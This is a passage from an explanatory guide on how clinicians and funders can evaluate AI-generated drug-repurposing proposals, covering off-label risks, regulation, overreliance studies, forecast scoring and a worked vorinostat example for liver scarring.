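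Off-label drug use without strong evidence seems to be associated with more harm. Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*. Side effects serious enough to stop the drug occurred 12.5 times per 10,000 patient-months for approved uses and 21.7 times for off-label uses without strong evidence. Off-label uses with strong evidence were about as safe as approved ones. Patients who receive unproven treatments may be sicker to begin with, so the drugs may not account for the whole difference.

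Doctors can act on AI proposals for new uses of existing drugs without waiting for a trial, because the drugs are already in pharmacies. The FDA approved vorinostat in 2006 for a cancer of immune cells in the skin. A liver specialist who finds Co-Scientist's explanation convincing could already prescribe it for liver scarring, based on tests in lab-grown tissue. The drug can cause blood clots and lower the number of platelets, the cell fragments that stop bleeding. Many people with advanced liver scarring already have too few platelets, so the drug's safety record in cancer patients may not apply to them.

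Prescribing an untested treatment is sometimes the right decision. Doctors at the University of Pennsylvania described a patient with a severe form of Castleman disease, an immune disorder that can shut down the organs. Other treatments had failed, and the patient was close to entering a hospice. A machine-learning system compared thousands of existing drugs and ranked adalimumab, an arthritis drug, as the best candidate. The patient took it and was still in remission almost two years later.

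The patient was close to death and had little to lose, so even a modest chance of success justified trying the drug. The recovery is decent evidence that the drug worked for that patient, because the disease had been getting worse. But it is poor evidence about the AI system, because doctors are much more likely to publish a dramatic recovery than a case in which the patient took the AI's suggestion and died.

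Ivermectin shows that the same freedom can lead to wide use of a treatment that doesn't help. In 2020, laboratory researchers found that this antiparasitic drug stopped the COVID-19 virus from multiplying in cells, though at concentrations far above those that normal doses produce in people. By August 2021, American pharmacies were filling about 88,000 prescriptions a week, compared with about 3,600 before the pandemic, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Large randomised trials later found no meaningful benefit. Doctors decided individually whether to prescribe it, and no committee could have asked them all to wait.

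### Right-to-try laws

The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 lets patients with a life-threatening disease ask a company for an experimental drug without the FDA's permission. The patients must have run out of approved treatments and be unable to join a trial. The company may refuse, and many do, because supplying the drug costs money and a death could complicate the drug's application for approval.

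This law is much less useful for AI proposals than its name suggests. The drug must have completed a Phase 1 trial and still be in active development, which rules out a molecule that an AI system has just designed. It must also be unapproved for any use, which rules out vorinostat and every other drug already on the market.

Patients could already get experimental drugs before 2018. Under expanded access, the rules that K.J.'s doctors used, the FDA reviews each request and allows about 99% of them, so its review was seldom the obstacle. The review also sometimes leads to a safer dose or better monitoring. Some states have gone further than the federal law. Montana lets licensed clinics offer drugs that have passed only Phase 1, even to people who aren't terminally ill.

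### Acting on a chatbot's advice

A patient who consults a chatbot and buys something online can avoid doctors as well as regulators. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read that table salt was bad for him and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt for three months with sodium bromide he had bought online. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks while the bromide left his body.

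His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody can be sure what the chatbot told him. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. The man seems to have applied this fact to his own body, where bromide is poisonous.

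A single case can't show how often this happens, and chatbots must also have sent many people to a doctor in time. But someone who treats himself has no colleague to object, and nobody records the result unless he ends up in a hospital.

### What the FDA's guidance on AI covers

The FDA's main guidance on AI in drug development, the January 2025 draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality for the regulator to rely on. It explicitly excludes drug discovery, so it doesn't cover the hypotheses that AI systems generate.

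Where the draft does apply, a company should define the question the AI model will help answer and the model's exact role, then judge the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. For example, a company might use a model to decide which trial participants can safely go home after a dose and which need a night in hospital. If a mistake could kill someone and nothing else would catch it, the company needs strong evidence that the model is accurate.

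The guidance leaves out discovery, which makes sense for a drug that has to go through trials. The FDA has never asked whether the idea for a drug came from a careful theory or a lucky accident, because the trials test the drug either way. But this reasoning fails for off-label use, because the FDA may never see trials of it. A doctor can take an idea from an AI system and try it on a patient without going through any step that the guidance covers.

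The FDA can regulate some medical software as a device, but this doesn't fully close the gap. A 2016 law exempts software that advises doctors if, among other conditions, it lets them review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Congress presumably assumed that doctors who can read the reasons will notice when the advice is wrong, but the experiments with medical students and trained physicians give little support for that.

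## How should an overseer review an AI proposal?

A doctor or funder who receives an AI proposal may be the last person to check it before somebody acts on it. Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for reviewing such proposals. Experiments give some support to several of the steps below, and the rest are supported only by argument.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the chance of success from comparable cases, before reading the explanation | Experiments on deciding first and on forecasting trials |
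| 2. List the links from intervention to outcome, with the evidence for each | Argument only |
| 3. Open the cited sources and check the inputs to any calculation | Experiments on sources, and counts of AI agents' errors |
| 4. Ask for the strongest case against, and for similar interventions that failed | Some experiments on showing both sides and on using similar trials |
| 5. Write down what result would refute the proposal | Indirect evidence from trial registration |
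| 6. Reject the proposal, test it or use it | The threshold calculation, which is an argument |

### Before reading the explanation

The overseer should first learn only what the intervention is, which disease and patients it is for, and how far testing has gone. A colleague can pass on these facts and hold back the AI's explanation. The overseer then looks up how similar proposals have done and writes down the probability that this one will work.

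An overseer can learn a surprising amount from comparable cases. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, had AI models read the plans of finished trials and predict how much the treated group would differ from the comparison group. Claude Sonnet 5's squared error was 57% lower than if it had guessed the average result for every trial. With the drug's name and description hidden, its error was still 46% lower, so most of its success came from knowing the disease, the outcome and the type of comparison. These figures somewhat understate how much the drug matters, because the rest of the plan often reveals the class of drug.

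After reading the explanation, the overseer can revise the estimate but should keep the first one on file. Few explanations justify going from 5% to 50%, because that multiplies the odds by 19, about as much as a positive randomised trial would justify.

### Links, sources and inputs

The overseer lists each link in the mechanism and notes whether it is supported by evidence from patients, animals or cells, or only by an argument. For the heart rhythm drugs, this list would have shown good evidence for every link except the one from extra heartbeats to death. It would not have revealed the unknown harmful pathway, so the list also needs a line for the intervention's other effects on the body.

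The overseer should then open the source for the weakest link and check whether it supports the claim, including whether the experiment was in people and whether it measured the outcome or a surrogate. Some sources may not exist. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing AI-written documents with invented citations.

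If the AI ran calculations, the overseer should check the inputs as well as the method. *DrugCoding* (2026) classifies the failures of three general-purpose AI agents on drug discovery tasks. In 44% to 59% of the failures, depending on the agent, it had chosen the right tools but given them at least one wrong input. It had chosen the wrong tools in only 5% or 6%. An overseer who reads only the description of the method would miss most of the input errors.

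### The case against

The overseer should ask for the best argument that the intervention won't work, preferably from a specialist or a different AI system. They should also ask for similar interventions that failed, because proposals rarely mention them. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that language models inherit the scientific literature's bias towards successful results. It proposes a test in which models would estimate how likely several hundred finished trials were to succeed, but it reports no results.

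There is modest evidence that the results of similar trials help predict a new trial's outcome. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to forecast trials whose results were not yet public. Forecasts often improved a little when the models could read the results of about 15 similar trials. In early experiments, giving the models animal and observational studies made their forecasts worse.

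Similar trials can mislead too. One model in the study found a closely related trial but missed that the new trial was enrolling the kind of patients the earlier one had excluded. For each comparable case, the overseer should ask what is different this time and whether anyone has shown that the difference matters.

Finally, before the results are known, the overseer writes down which result would lead them to reject the proposal. Otherwise it is too easy to explain a failure away, for example by suggesting that the drug would work in newly diagnosed patients.

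*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides indirect evidence for this step from large heart disease trials funded by one American institute. Researchers began to register their main outcomes in advance in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things changed over those years, including the quality of ordinary care, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

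### Measures against overreliance

Researchers have tried several ways to stop people from accepting an AI's wrong advice, the simplest of which is to make them decide first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. People in these groups accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

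Deciding before seeing the AI's answer only partly protects an overseer from wrong advice. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, the medical students all gave an answer before they saw the AI's, but many still switched away from the correct drug when the AI's advice was wrong.

Another measure is to show the overseer arguments both for and against the proposal. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 80 people checked factual claims. People who read an AI's one-sided explanation relied on it too much when it was wrong. This happened less among people who read both why the claim might be true and why it might be false, but they were not significantly more accurate than people using an ordinary search engine.

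Sources seem to make people rely less on wrong answers, but this may be mainly because the links look respectable, not because people read them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in an earlier experiment opened a link only 22% to 28% of the time.

In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. The 208 participants each judged eight claims, deciding whether to use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. They used the evidence more than any other information. But 83% of those who saw no real explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. An overseer may therefore do better to read the sources before the explanation. Participants still accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts. Everyone could see the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much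 it helped.

The same experiment shows that an AI's stated certainty can mislead people. Participants accepted 63% of verdicts when the AI reported high certainty and 47% when it reported low certainty, even though the researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be correct. Stated uncertainty can help when it is informative. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people AI answers to medical questions. When the answers came with wording such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less and were right more often.

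General warnings about AI errors do little. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnoses. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, since it helped them catch errors in three kinds of task. Reviewers of drug proposals, for example, might be told that AI agents often mistake proteins that merely accompany a disease for proteins that cause it.

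Reducing overreliance on AI doesn't necessarily improve people's judgement. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three measures: a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that left people to work out the final answer. The 400 participants answered logic questions or estimated quantities from pictures. The measures reduced overreliance but generally did not make participants better at using good advice and rejecting bad advice.

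Suppose an overseer receives 200 proposed treatments, 20 of which would work, and accepts half of each kind: 10 effective treatments and 90 useless ones. If a measure makes the overseer accept half as many of each, the numbers fall to 5 and 45. Far fewer patients get a useless treatment, which may be well worth losing 5 effective ones, but 90% of the accepted treatments are still useless. To lower that share, the overseer needs new information about the treatments, which usually means testing them.

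### Small and flexible tests

A test doesn't have to begin with thousands of patients. The right design depends mainly on how quickly the outcome appears and whether the intervention's effect wears off.

A small randomised trial suits an outcome that researchers can measure in every patient within months, such as lung capacity or pain. With 30 patients in each group, it will usually detect only an effect large enough to move the average patient past about three-quarters of the comparison group. It can't show whether a treatment prevents rare events such as strokes. Researchers should still count deaths, however few they expect. The deaths in the small lorcainide trial were an early warning about heart rhythm drugs, but the team dismissed them because it wasn't studying mortality.

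A trial can also have just one patient, who switches several times between treatment and placebo, in random order and without knowing which is which. *N-of-1 Trial of a Statin, Placebo, or No Treatment to Assess Side Effects* (Wood, Howard and colleagues, 2020) used this "n-of-1" method with 60 people who had given up statins, which lower cholesterol, because of side effects. Over a year, each had four months of statin, four of placebo and four of no tablets. Compared with taking no tablets, the placebo caused about 90% as much extra discomfort as the statin, so the drug itself caused very little of that discomfort.

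This method works when the condition is stable and long-lasting and the treatment starts and stops acting quickly. It is useless if the treatment cures the patient or the disease changes slowly. Its result applies to one patient, though researchers can combine many such trials, as Wood and colleagues did.

When several candidate treatments target one disease, an adaptive trial is often the best choice. Researchers change the trial as results arrive, following rules they set beforehand. They may drop a failing drug or add a new one, as the RECOVERY team did during the pandemic. Sharing a comparison group also reduces the number of patients needed. Five separate trials with 200 people per group need 2,000 people, while one trial of all five drugs needs 1,200. But testing five useless drugs at the usual 2.5% standard gives roughly a 12% chance that at least one looks good, so the rules have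 to allow for that. The design helps much less if outcomes take years, because recruitment may end before there are results to act on.

Staged use means giving an intervention to a few patients or hospitals first and expanding only if it meets conditions set in advance. It suits interventions that people can withdraw immediately and whose harms appear quickly, such as software that suggests insulin doses. Choosing at random which hospitals start first gives a fair comparison with those still waiting. Without a comparison, doctors can easily convince themselves that a useless treatment works, as in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues.

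The stopping rules should include a numerical threshold and identify who has the power to stop the intervention. They should also account for the fact that a small first stage can miss serious harms. If none of the first 60 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 20.

### Scoring an AI's forecasts

An overseer who uses the same AI system repeatedly can ask it for the probability that each proposal will succeed, then compare those forecasts with the results. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cautions that a low score alone doesn't show how much information a model gets from each question.

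For example, if 10% of proposals work, someone who says "10%" every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about them. An AI that says "60%" every time scores 0.34. The overseer should therefore compare the AI's score with the score from always giving the base rate.

The AI that makes a proposal isn't necessarily its best judge. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents designed experiments and forecast the results. Their forecasts scored 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for the base rate, but they were not measurably better than those of an AI model that had read only the original paper and the plans. The average forecast of six such models scored 0.179. Some agents, including GPT-6 Astra, were overconfident, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were underconfident. Asking several models that did not write the proposal to forecast its results is therefore an easy way to improve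 on the proposer's own forecast.

Forecasts of drug trial results are more accurate than guessing, but not accurate enough to replace the trials. The table gives the accuracy Wang and colleagues found on trials with no public results before the end of August 2025, where guessing would score 50%. The first two columns show results for simple statistical models trained on older trials.

| Question | Random forest | Small neural network | o3-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
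|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the treatment significantly better than the comparison? | 62% | 68% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Did the trial meet the endpoint? | 66% | 68% | 59% | 58% | 58% |

On the second question, the simple models did better than the language models. These language models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

At 74% accuracy, a favourable forecast from GPT-5 is modest evidence of success. If GPT-5 is equally accurate for successes and failures, the likelihood ratio is about 2.8, so a favourable forecast would raise a 10% chance of success to 24%. Genetic support for a drug's target is evidence of similar strength.

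Koyun's results suggest that information about the particular drug accounts for little of this accuracy. It reduced Claude Sonnet 5's error by about 20%, with a range from 8% to 31%. It reduced the error of two smaller models by about 8%, and a statistical model trained on the trial registry did worse with the drug's details. Sonnet's predictions did depend on the drug, since swapping the treatment and comparison groups reversed their direction in 86% of cases. But some of the trial results may have been in its training data. In the one test that ruled this out, which used an older model, Llama 3.1, information about the drug reduced error by 1%, with a range from a 10% increase to a 12% reduction.

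Companies already sell such forecasts. Beasley (2026) reports in the Reuters article *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* that in July the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT gave the agency its predictions for several prominent trials before the results were known, and was right in five of six cases. It correctly predicted the failure of del-desiran, a muscular dystrophy drug for which Novartis had predicted sales of $5 billion a year. Sharing predictions beforehand is much better than announcing successes afterwards. But someone tossing a coin would get at least five of six right 11% of the time, so this record needs to be much longer.

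### More proposals than trials

AI can produce proposals much faster than anyone can test them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost. In mathematics, an AI system can therefore produce huge numbers of bad candidates and keep the rare good one. In biology, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so testing bad candidates takes considerable time and money.

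More investment in AI won't remove the bottleneck if it mostly speeds up the earlier stages. Beasley cites a McKinsey report that investment in AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025, with spending concentrated on tasks such as designing molecules rather than on proving that drugs work.

Cheap laboratory tests can reduce the number of proposals that need trials. Suppose 5 of 100 proposals would work, and a test passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad. Then 4 good proposals and 19 bad ones remain, so the funder runs 23 trials instead of 100. If each test costs $20,000 and each trial costs $5 million, the funder spends $2 million on tests and avoids $385 million of trials, but loses one good treatment. An overseer can also limit how many proposals each AI system may submit, which forces the system to rank them. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a limit improves the proposals.

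Leaving the intermediate checks to AI agents is risky because an early mistake can spread to later steps. Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, describes a chemistry agent that was checking whether a molecule had known side effects on the liver and bile ducts. It made a small error and carried on, so a wrong answer could become the basis for its next decisions. *Mozi* (2026) describes an agent that picks a version of a protein with no role in the disease, which makes every later calculation useless, however well the agent does it. If each of 20 steps is 98% reliable and errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 67% of the time.

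Some errors do not make a proposal worse. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) describes an agent that used a prediction tool to pick 402 of 2,009 compounds for a heart safety test. In one series, altered output from the tool changed the agent's list in six of eight cases. But each swap replaced one compound known to be risky with another, so the list was no worse.

*Mozi* recommends checks between stages, so that an agent can't build on a result until that result has passed. This recommendation is sensible but untested. A person should make at least the first check, on the choice of target, because every later stage depends on that choice.

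### Vorinostat for liver scarring

Suppose the head of a liver clinic, who also controls a small research budget, receives Co-Scientist's proposal to treat scarring with the cancer drug vorinostat.

Before reading the explanation, the overseer looks for comparable cases. Fewer than 2% of drugs in one analysis reached the market in a new field of medicine, and about 5% of treatments tested in animals eventually won approval. A starting estimate of 4% seems fair.

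| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Enough of the drug reaches the scar-forming cells | Blood levels in cancer patients, most of whom had healthier livers |
| It blocks its target, HDAC, in those cells | Laboratory experiments |
| Fewer new scar-forming cells appear | Lab-grown human tissue and rodents |
| Existing scars shrink or stop growing | Unknown in people |
| Fewer patients suffer liver failure | Mostly correlation |

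The last link has some better evidence. When doctors cure hepatitis C, scars often shrink and fewer patients develop liver failure. But the cure also removes the virus that was injuring the liver, so we can't tell from these patients what would happen if a drug reduced the scarring while the injury continued.

An overseer who checks the sources will find the two problems described earlier. The 91% figure doesn't measure the amount of scar, and the experiment tested only whether the drug prevents new scars.

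The case against the drug is strong. HDAC is active in most tissues, so the drug could also cause harm in many places outside the liver. It can lower platelet counts, which are already low in many of these patients, and its label specifies a lower dose for patients with poor liver function. Selonsertib, simtuzumab and cenicriviroc all failed in trials despite plausible mechanisms against liver scarring. Some patients also have alternatives. The FDA approved resmetirom in 2024 and semaglutide in 2025, both on surrogate outcomes, for scarring from fatty liver disease that has not reached cirrhosis.

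The experiments in human tissue support the proposal, but most drugs in the comparison group also had encouraging laboratory results, so a likelihood ratio of 2 is about right. That raises the estimate from 4% to 8%. Using the drug now would make sense only if the benefit if it works were at least about twelve times the harm if it fails, and nothing in the evidence suggests that it is.

The overseer decides to keep vorinostat out of ordinary care for liver scarring and to pay for two laboratory tests. Researchers can keep thin slices of human liver alive for several days, including slices from scarred livers removed during transplants. In the first test, they add vorinostat to such slices at concentrations patients can tolerate. In the second, they give it to animals only after scars have formed. Both tests address the weakest link that can be tested in a laboratory, and they cost far less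 than a trial. The overseer records in advance that the proposal fails if the slices don't make less collagen or the animals' scars don't improve, and asks several AI models to forecast both results so that someone can score the forecasts.

If the drug passes both tests, a small randomised trial would be reasonable, with perhaps 60 patients whose livers still work fairly well. Switching each patient between treatments wouldn't work because scars change too slowly. The trial should compare scarring before and after a year of treatment, and an independent monitor should stop the drug in anyone whose platelets fall below a set level. A good result would justify a larger trial but not routine use, since selonsertib also looked promising at this stage.

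The overseer should also refuse a request to give the drug to a patient dying of liver failure, unless the laboratory tests change the assessment of its benefits and risks. Someone with little to lose can reasonably try an unproven drug, but this patient needs existing scars to shrink quickly, which is the effect with the least evidence, and is also the patient most likely to bleed if platelets fall.
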